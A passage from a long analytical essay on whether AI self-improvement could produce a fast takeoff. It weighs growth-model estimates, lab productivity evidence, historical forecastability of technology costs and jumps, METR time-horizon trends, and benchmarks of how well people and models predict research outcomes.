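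*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought in August 2026, argues that these growth models usually describe a growing supply of AI labor and leave out growth in intelligence itself, so they may understate what could happen. It adds that they also leave out the minimum time each round of improvement takes, so they may overstate how much AI self-improvement can speed up. The first criticism depends on how much more a smarter researcher can discover, which nobody has measured well.

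### Whether the loop can sustain itself today

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop is before full automation. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that would speed up even if companies stopped adding people and chips. This can happen only if each improvement in AI raises research effort enough to make the next improvement larger.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, progress accelerates only if those points more than double research effort, which means each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent.

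To estimate the actual gain, they compared two of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so the loop has a little under 60 percent of the strength it needs.

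The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own impressions, and Cunningham and his coauthors think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4 percent per point, and the loop would have to become about four to seven times as strong.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be underestimating it too.

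Other reasonable inputs make the loop look much stronger. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, so that *r* is about 1.6, the threshold falls to about 9 percent per point, almost exactly the estimated gain. If it grows tenfold, the threshold is 7 percent and the loop is already strong enough. (The tenfold estimate is more recent than the figures for research effort, however, and effort may have grown faster since then.)

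An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the gain over those eight would be 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They mention OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

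In METR (2026), a note about the paper, two of the authors describe the calibration as very loose and as a first draft. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A feedback loop that is too weak on software alone might still succeed if better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Davidson and three economists worked out the general mathematics of such combined loops in April 2026. In the version that Cunningham and his coauthors use, a software loop at 0.6 would need another 0.4 from the other loops to reach 1. Those other loops are slower, so they are more likely to produce a gradual takeoff than a fast one.

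Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expects AI agents to do well where they can test ideas cheaply, such as in the prompts and tools around a model. Pretraining may be harder for them to improve because testing a change at full scale takes a lot of time and money.

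### Evidence from the laboratories

AI companies can observe more of this feedback loop than outsiders can. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that delegating work to AI is already speeding up its AI development, though it doesn't consider full self-improvement inevitable. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers in half of the comparisons, and a model tested in April 2026 did so in 64 percent.

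Neither measurement shows how much faster AI itself is improving. A programmer who writes eight times as much code may still have to wait for the same experiment to finish. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

METR studied the question with unpublished data from Anthropic. Its report, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, found that AI progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. This figure is AI's share of the acceleration, so it doesn't show how large the acceleration was. If progress had risen from 10 points a year to 15, for example, AI would account for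 four of the extra five.

Naam sees no sign of acceleration yet, and he reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas do see acceleration, but they find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. They conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. METR used Anthropic's internal capability index, whose underlying data outsiders can't check, instead of the public ECI. A company that spends much more on research may also progress faster even while its returns are falling. The evidence that AI helps with AI research is fairly good, but it fits both a feedback loop that soon weakens and one that soon becomes self-sustaining.

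### *From AGI to ASI* and the difficulty of seeing a ceiling

Genewein and colleagues decline to predict which way the loop will go. They start with three yearly trends: computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, company spending on chips about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about eleven each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Another decade at the rounded rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

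They don't know how much more capable this would make AI. Capability will rise in a straight line if each further gain takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, and exponentially if it grows in proportion to effective compute. Self-improvement could make it rise faster still until something limits it, and they say nobody knows when that will happen.

Early data can't settle how far AI software can improve. Suppose software would improve exponentially except for a ceiling, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At a thousandth of the ceiling, growth is only 0.1 percent slower than it would be without one, and no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is 10 percent slower, which researchers might notice, but by then only a little over three doublings remain.

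Genewein and his coauthors cite a finding that most gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes, and relatively little came from rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The surprises in many small changes tend to average out, so the rate of progress looks more predictable than Popper's admirers might expect. But small errors in the yearly rate still compound. If efficiency improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, after ten years it will be about a thousand times higher than it would have been at the slower rate.

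### When new ideas change *r*

A follower of Popper could object that *r* can change. It describes how hard past ideas were to find, and one new idea could change how researchers find all the later ones. A way to test algorithms without long training runs would raise *r*, while exhausting current methods would lower it. We can't predict from past data when either will happen.

Modelers mostly accept that the returns to AI research are unknown. Davidson and Houlden let *r*, their measure of these returns, fall as software improves, but they leave out both radically new approaches and the possibility that current methods soon stop working. They admit that they therefore underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the strength of the feedback loop changes, and want companies to keep measuring it. We can use their condition to check whether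 progress would accelerate now, but it doesn't guarantee that the acceleration will last.

These replies are reasonable, and they turn the objection into a reason to use a wider range for *r*. The next table shows the effect by comparing Davidson and Houlden's threefold margin around 1.2 with a tenfold margin, which allows *r* to be anywhere from 0.12 to 12. It uses the same 24 doublings as before, with *p* at 0.3 and no limit on software, and counts them as the whole takeoff.

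| Initial speedup | Margin around *r* = 1.2 | Fast | Gradual | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Threefold | 63% | 22% | 14% |
| 8 times | Tenfold | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 times | Threefold | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| 2 times | Tenfold | 34% | 28% | 38% |

In both cases, the wider range for *r* halves the chance of a gradual takeoff, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But it makes a fast takeoff less likely when progress starts eight times faster and more likely when it starts twice as fast, because widening the range makes whichever outcome the narrower range favored less likely. The effect on the chance of a fast takeoff therefore depends on the size of the initial speedup, and the evidence for that size is mostly a few interviews and the modelers' guesses.

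## How predictable the pace of technology has been

The growth models rely on a few years of data about AI. Some other technologies have records that go back decades, and the people who improved them didn't know beforehand which ideas would work. We can use these records to test whether it's possible to forecast the pace of progress without foreseeing the ideas.

### Forecasting costs without foreseeing inventions

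Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran such a test. They admit that forecasting innovation "might seem to be an oxymoron", since people usually think of innovations as new and unanticipated. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer, then dropped the 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, leaving 53.

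These technologies improve at very different rates. The price per watt of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while coal costs about what it did in 1890, after inflation. Farmer and Lafond forecast each technology's cost by assuming that its average yearly percentage change over the previous five years would continue, without trying to explain why the rates differ.

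Behind this method is a model called a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by the technology's usual percentage (the drift) plus a random shock. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* the drift and *n* the shock, then

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*.

Shocks in a random walk are permanent. Suppose a battery usually gets 10 percent cheaper each year, but a shortage keeps its price flat this year. If prices fluctuated around a fixed trend line, the price would fall by 19 percent next year to return to the line. In a random walk, it falls by the usual 10 percent and stays a year behind the old trend.

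Farmer and Lafond then made forecasts from every possible starting year in the past, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the data available by that year. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

If the shocks are independent, the average squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, is proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. The first term comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from misjudging the drift. A forecaster who gets the yearly rate wrong by one percentage point is off by about 20 points after 20 years. The next table shows how both terms grow when *m* is 5.

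| Years ahead | From new shocks (*τ*) | From misjudging the drift (*τ*²/5) | Typical error, compared with one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 times |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 9.1 times |

The actual errors grew with the horizon in much the same way. But the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding one parameter, which they fitted to the errors. The formula then predicted both the size and the spread of the errors quite well.

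"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" puts odds on the future cost of solar panels, which had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year. It gives a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Its median forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents a watt, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. That range is very wide, but it is much narrower than it would be without any basis for odds.

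I think this is good evidence against the strongest version of the unpredictability premise, at least for ordinary technologies. Deutsch says nobody can give probabilities for things that depend on future knowledge. All of these costs depended on future knowledge, yet a formula with no information about inventions gave roughly the right odds for them.

But the test was somewhat easier than real forecasting, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving and excluded those that weren't. A forecaster in the 1970s couldn't have known to leave out nuclear electricity, whose cost went up. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years.

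They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. On average, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, both measured in logarithms. If AI software becomes three times as efficient in an average year and fits this pattern, the gain in any one year would typically be between about 1.3 and 7 times. This is only a rough guide, since no technology in their data improved that fast.

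### Why many small surprises can add up to a steady pace

The cost of a technology can be predictable even when individual inventions aren't, because improvements that turn out better than expected partly offset those that turn out worse. Suppose a field makes 100 independent improvements a year, and the size of each one is so uncertain that its standard deviation equals its mean. The yearly total then has a mean 100 times that of a single improvement but a standard deviation only 10 times as large (the square root of 100), so it typically varies by about 10 percent.

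With 10,000 improvements a year, the total varies by only 1 percent. With four, it varies by 50 percent.

The improvements also have to be independent. If they all need the same scarce equipment, for example, a shortage will hold them all back at once. If the correlation between any two of the 100 improvements is just 0.1, the yearly total varies by 33 percent, and even a million improvements a year wouldn't bring that below about 32 percent. Improvements in AI depend on the same chips and budgets, and often on the same basic design.

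Averaging also fails when a few discoveries are very large. Suppose a field's small improvements add up to 100 units of progress every year, and each year there is a 10 percent chance of one more discovery worth 1,000 units. Progress averages 200 units a year, but it is 100 in most years and 1,100 in the rest. There is a 59 percent chance that five years of records will include no large discovery. Someone relying on such records would think progress was perfectly steady and estimate it at half the true average.

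A short, smooth record can't rule out rare, large discoveries. Farmer and Lafond looked for evidence that extreme shocks were more common than their model assumed and found little. But many of their records cover only ten to twenty years, too short to tell us much about discoveries that come once a century.

### Large jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts (2015) looked for such discoveries directly, to help judge whether AI is likely to make a sudden jump. Its researchers offered a bounty for suggestions and examined 38 trends, some spanning thousands of years. Grace (2020) describes their findings in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

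Grace and her colleagues measured jumps in years of earlier progress. For each new record, they extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how much longer it would have taken to reach that record. They called a jump large if it equaled at least a hundred years of earlier progress, and robust if Grace judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

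Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and five more caused robust jumps equal to ten to a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the trend, but the trend was too unclear to make this remarkable. Nuclear weapons are probably the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

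Large, robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend, and for 38 percent in trends that had at least one. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. In some fields, then, innovations differ too much in size for averaging to work, but most progress came in smaller steps even in this sample.

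Some jumps came from steady progress that people weren't measuring. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic rose about fourfold in 1919, when the first aeroplane flew across without stopping. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a transatlantic record until they could fly 1,600 miles. Grace thinks someone who followed the speed of rockets could likewise have predicted the jump that came with the first intercontinental missile. It would have been much harder to predict the jump in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists believed theory ruled out superconductors warmer than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, until researchers found one that worked at over 90.

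Famous discoveries don't always cause jumps in progress either. The researchers saw no jump in progress against syphilis in America, measured by cases or deaths, after penicillin was introduced. An earlier drug already worked nearly as well, although it was much more unpleasant to take.

The two AI trends in the study had no substantial jumps. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a 2008 program stood out for being four years ahead of the trend.

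It is hard to treat this as evidence against a fast takeoff, because the study's definition of a jump could exclude one. Suppose again that AI software has been doubling in efficiency every six months and that a takeoff consists of ten doublings. Those doublings equal five years of progress at the old pace. Even if they all happened overnight, they would fall short of the ten years needed to count as a moderate jump.

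Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant to takeoff. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace says this was a quick observation that someone should check. If it is correct, a sudden improvement in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

### Steady progress and a growing workforce

A trend can also stay smooth for decades while the conditions behind it change a great deal. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied this by splitting growth into two parts:

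growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth of about 35 percent a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the amount of research behind this growth by adding up the research spending of about forty chip and equipment makers and dividing it by the wages of highly educated workers. By 2014, the industry was using about 18 times as much research as in 1971 to get the same growth rate, which means research productivity had fallen by 6.8 percent a year.

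The productivity of chip research fell by every estimate, but the size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. The most cautious estimate, which counts only the share of each company's research that went into chips, is an 8-fold fall. Counting only Intel and its competitor AMD gives a fall of about 350-fold. Productivity in crop-yield research also fell, by about 5 percent a year. For the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

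Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage. They acknowledge that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. Their result resembles Rescher's law, though they measure percentage gains and he counted first-rate findings.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute this interpretation. They followed the patents of US companies over 45 years and found that the average number of patents for a given amount of research has risen, while companies' growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, has fallen. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a patent on a trivial change counts as much as one on the transistor.

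*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Washington think tank EIG, explains why the dispute matters for AI. If the main problem is that each researcher achieves less, adding researchers solves it, and AI could supply them. If ideas are still easy to find but now lead to less growth, more researchers may help much less.

The figures for Moore's Law don't support the claim that falling research productivity makes an intelligence explosion unlikely. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while yearly research effort doubled only about four times. If the total amount of research ever done grew as fast as the yearly amount, chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of total research, so *r* was about 5. With the 350-fold figure for growth in research effort, *r* was about 2.5. For the US economy, where research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year and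 productivity by roughly 2 percent, the same calculation gives an *r* of about a half.

Progress in chips was steady despite such a high *r* because people, rather than chips, did the research. Companies increased the number of researchers at a fairly regular rate, which happened to offset the growing difficulty. In the next table, only the number of researchers changes. The relationship between research and chip density stays the same, on the assumption that twice as many researchers do twice as much research.

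| Number of researchers after 1971 | What happens to chip density |
|---|---|
| Grows 18-fold by 2014, as it did | Doubles every two years, about 21 times in all |
| Stays at its 1971 level | Doubles more and more slowly, about 10 times by 2014 |
| Doubles whenever chip density doubles | Doubles faster and faster, without limit, in under five years |

In the last row, the same relationship that kept progress steady for 43 years would have produced explosive growth if the technology had supplied its own researchers. So we can infer little from a steady trend about what would happen in that case. The row can't describe real chips, because people have to make them in factories.

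Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so quickly because research effort rose so quickly. With diminishing returns, a field that does more research gets to the hard problems sooner. If so, the fall of 6.8 percent a year would have been slower with fewer researchers and faster with more.

Data on costs rarely show whether progress depends on time or on effort. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). The two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, as expected if production grows exponentially, because both methods then predict the same curve. In a takeoff, research effort might grow a thousandfold in a year, and forecasts based on time would then be very different from forecasts based on effort.

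### The AI trends up to 2026

Recent AI progress has been steady by one measure. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). If doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, that rate is equivalent to about three doublings a year.

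The pace clearly changed over the longer record. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Extending the earlier trend for two years would have predicted a gain of about 16 points instead of about 30. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year after September 2024. So a new idea, or a small group of them, may have changed the rate of progress for years.

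METR's time horizon is the length of time people take to do tasks that AI completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The growth rate since 2023 was within 11 percent of the rate for the whole period, though progress might have sped up in 2024.

METR (2026) published new estimates in January, using a revised set of tasks. The doubling time now depended heavily on the start date of the fit. In the last column of this table, I assume that an AI system can do tasks that take a person one working day, and extend each trend for two years.

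| Start of the period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 working days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 working days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 295 working days |

The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. METR has since lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, and it considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable until it has longer tasks. The best models have already reached that level, so it is hard to tell which of the three trends still holds.

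Farmer and Lafond's work helps explain why there is no obviously right period to choose. If the underlying rate is constant, a longer record gives a better estimate of it. Their forecasts kept improving as they used more data, up to the 16 years they tested. But if the rate has changed, the old data make the estimate worse. Starting in 2024 avoids that problem, but leaves so few models that a couple of unusually good ones can shift the trend. The resulting forecast error grows in proportion to how far ahead we extend the trend.

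### Extending a trend into a takeoff

If the Capabilities Index keeps rising by 14 points a year, ten doublings will take a little over three years, so takeoff will be gradual. This forecast assumes that whatever has been driving progress will continue at the same pace. Companies have rapidly increased their spending on chips and researchers. Progress could slow down if they stop increasing it so quickly, as in the second row of the Moore's Law table, or speed up if AI systems take over the research, as in the third.

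Past technologies give little idea of whether AI takeoff will be fast or slow, because none of them did most of the research on itself. Some did have accelerating trends. The size of British warships grew along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s if it had continued. In the 1850s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace calculates that the ship was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating one. It was a commercial failure, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Someone who looked only at the curve in 1858 could not have told how soon it would end.

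A steady trend is more useful for noticing that a takeoff has begun. Scores on Epoch's index are uncertain by a point or two in either direction. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the best score would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, which might be just enough to notice. But half of a six-month takeoff would be over by then, and companies may use their best models internally before anyone outside can test them.

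Researchers would also need to find out why progress had sped up. The index began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024, when people still did most AI research, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI has begun to improve itself. Researchers would have to measure how much of the research AI was doing and whether progress was outpacing the growth in chips and staff.

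## How well research results and AI progress have been predicted

Researchers have started testing how well people and AI systems predict the results of individual experiments, and forecasters have a short record of predictions about AI progress as a whole. Predicting experiments also matters directly for takeoff speed, because an AI system that correctly predicted which experiments would fail could skip them.

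### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether it is possible to predict which of two research ideas will work better. Each question described two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, and left out the results. The right answer was the idea that had done better on most of the benchmarks in a published paper. They collected 1,585 test questions, each with at least one idea published after June 2024, their cutoff for the language models' knowledge.

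Twenty-five language-processing researchers answered 45 of these questions on topics they knew well. Five people answered each question, each spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45, or 48.9 percent, about the same as chance. The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more often than if they had guessed. An expert's answer matched the majority 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for five people flipping coins.

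OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent on the full test. Wen and colleagues asked the models every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as right only if it was right both times, so guessing at random each time would have scored 25 percent, not 50. After training on 6,000 pairs of older ideas, and with a tool for searching older papers, GPT-4.1 scored 77 percent. It also got 29 of the experts' 45 questions right, or 64.4 percent.

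The jump from 52 to 77 percent suggests that past results contain patterns that also hold for newer ideas. The trained model did about equally well when the older idea had won, so it wasn't simply picking the newer one. The comparison with experts is less secure, because random guessing would get at least 29 of 45 questions right about 4 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 questions about unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have read about. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

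In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got almost the same score, 77.1 percent, with a much smaller model trained on ideas from public leaderboards. GPT-5 scored 61.1 percent without such training. But their main test was easier in one way, because the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model didn't have to predict later results from earlier ones.

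In all these tests, somebody had already written the ideas down, so the experts were like the laboratory that has a list of 200 ideas and doesn't know which will work. Popper's proof shows only that no method can get every such question right. The experts did much worse than that limit requires, and the trained models did better than the experts but were still far from perfectly reliable.

### Predicting the size of an effect

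A laboratory also needs to know how much an idea will help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and estimating taxi fares. Half the time, they asked for a change that would make the program worse, so that scores would both rise and fall. Five leading models then predicted the new score from the code and a description of the change. The analysis covers the 269 changes with usable results.

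The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82 percent of the time. Its *R*², the share of the variation that its predictions and the real changes have in common, was 0.49. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked first in a long list would on average bring about 70 percent of the gain of the best one (the square root of 0.49). But its accuracy depended heavily on the task, with an *R*² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

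Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For each unit of actual change, Opus 5.5's predictions rose by 0.61 units. But an uncertain forecaster's predictions should vary less than the results do. A good weather forecaster rarely predicts a record high a week ahead, so the forecasts for record-setting days are usually too low. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an *R*² of 0.49 would make predictions that rise by 0.49 units for each unit of actual change, which is less than Opus 5.5's 0.61.

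We can also fit a line that estimates the result from the prediction. Its slope is *R*² divided by the slope of the first line, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicted one more unit of improvement, the program improved by about 0.8 units more on average, so by this measure its predictions were slightly too extreme. The slope is between 0.6 and 0.8 for all five models.

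Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because repeating an experiment can give a different result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this variation in *TasteVal* by running 24 experiments nine times each. They then asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same project and their scores. They compared each model's error with the typical change in score from one experiment to the next.

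| Forecaster | Average error, as a share of the typical change |
|---|---|
| Someone who always predicts the last score | 0.61 |
| The best models so far | about 0.4 |
| A perfect forecaster | at least 0.21 |

The models have therefore closed about half the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that, at the recent pace, the models will have closed 90 percent of it by about October 2030.

AI systems have improved much faster at running research projects than at predicting the results of experiments. In the main part of *TasteVal*, a model designs experiments on eight research problems and another AI system carries them out. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same result, though the uncertainty is large (the 95 percent range is 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient). This fits the earlier point that discovery doesn't require much foresight if trials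 take little time and computing. These trials took fairly little of both, since each project had a single chip for 40 hours and scoring usually took less than ten minutes.

Experiments in the natural sciences are harder to predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), leading models predicted between 14 and 26 percent of results correctly, and experts about 20 percent. The experts' accuracy rose from 5 percent on the questions they considered least predictable to 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. This suggests that people who can't predict most results may still be able to give useful probabilities.

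### Foreseeing the idea itself

It is harder to test whether anyone can foresee an idea that nobody has written down. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature on a topic up to a certain date and asked for up to five ideas that researchers would pursue next. Another model then compared these ideas with the papers that came out later. The team ran this test 624 times across 52 topics.

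A forecast can succeed in this test by being vague. Someone who predicts that researchers will combine two popular methods will probably be right, without foreseeing how they will do it or whether it will work. The Stone Age forecaster could likewise have predicted that loads would get easier to move without describing the wheel. Qwen2.5, an older and smaller model than GPT-4.1, scored higher, but its ideas were also broader. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of its advantage came from breadth, and they warn against treating a match as a precise prediction.

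Research doesn't always need an idea that is new in this strong sense. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted in their projects. Most used or combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Of the human experts' solutions, 20 percent adjusted known recipes, 72 percent combined known parts, 8 percent changed a part, and none contained a new component.

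A good deal of measurable progress can come from new combinations of existing ideas. But 40 hours of work on one chip is unlikely to produce an idea as important as the transformer, so the results provide little evidence about the rare, large ideas that could make the rate of progress unpredictable.

### How much AI helps programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment METR ran in early 2025 that also tested people's forecasts of how much AI speeds up work. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. The table shows how long people thought a task would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without it.

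| Source of the estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts, beforehand | 62 minutes |
| The programmers, beforehand | 76 minutes |
| The programmers, afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measurement | 119 minutes |

All three groups got the direction wrong. The unpredictability of future ideas can't explain this, because the AI tools already existed and programmers could try them. The programmers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. This is a good reason to distrust takeoff forecasts that start from researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps them, as some estimates of the feedback loop do.

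METR (2026) repeated the study with AI tools from late 2025 and estimated that AI now reduced the time per task by 18 percent for returning programmers and by 4 percent for new recruits. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. For the returning programmers, the range runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because AI had become useful enough to distort the results. According to its progress report, programmers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, since they might have been randomly assigned to do them without AI. Many also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on any one task. The programmers' original forecast of a 24 percent saving may therefore have been roughly right for the tools available a year later.

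Forecasts of how much AI will speed up research as a whole are even harder to check. In METR (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions, so nobody can score a forecast until its condition is met.

### Forecasts of benchmarks

Benchmark forecasts have the longest record, though it goes back only a few years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all subjects.

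The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that language models scored much higher on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than either superforecasters or experts had anticipated. The superforecasters, despite their good record on elections and wars, underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

A later survey had more mixed results. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of the year, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened. The starting values below include available scores for OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced in December 2024.

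| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

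These forecasts are fairly impressive. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, although nobody could have listed the ideas that would produce the scores. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, though two of them were barely above it. Even if each result were equally likely to fall above or below the median, four of the five would be above it about one time in six.

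The survey's respondents weren't typical forecasters. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. People can therefore disagree by decades about general AI while making similarly accurate forecasts of next year's benchmarks, so we can't judge whose view of takeoff to trust by how well they forecast benchmarks.

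The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

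The same experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. So they predicted that it would grow about 2.3-fold in eight months, and then take another three or four years to grow by about the same factor. Even on the slowest of METR's trends, in which the horizon doubles every 196 days, it would grow from three hours to eight in about nine months. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown right after 2026, or they may not have compared their two answers.

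### AI 2027 and the arrival of general AI
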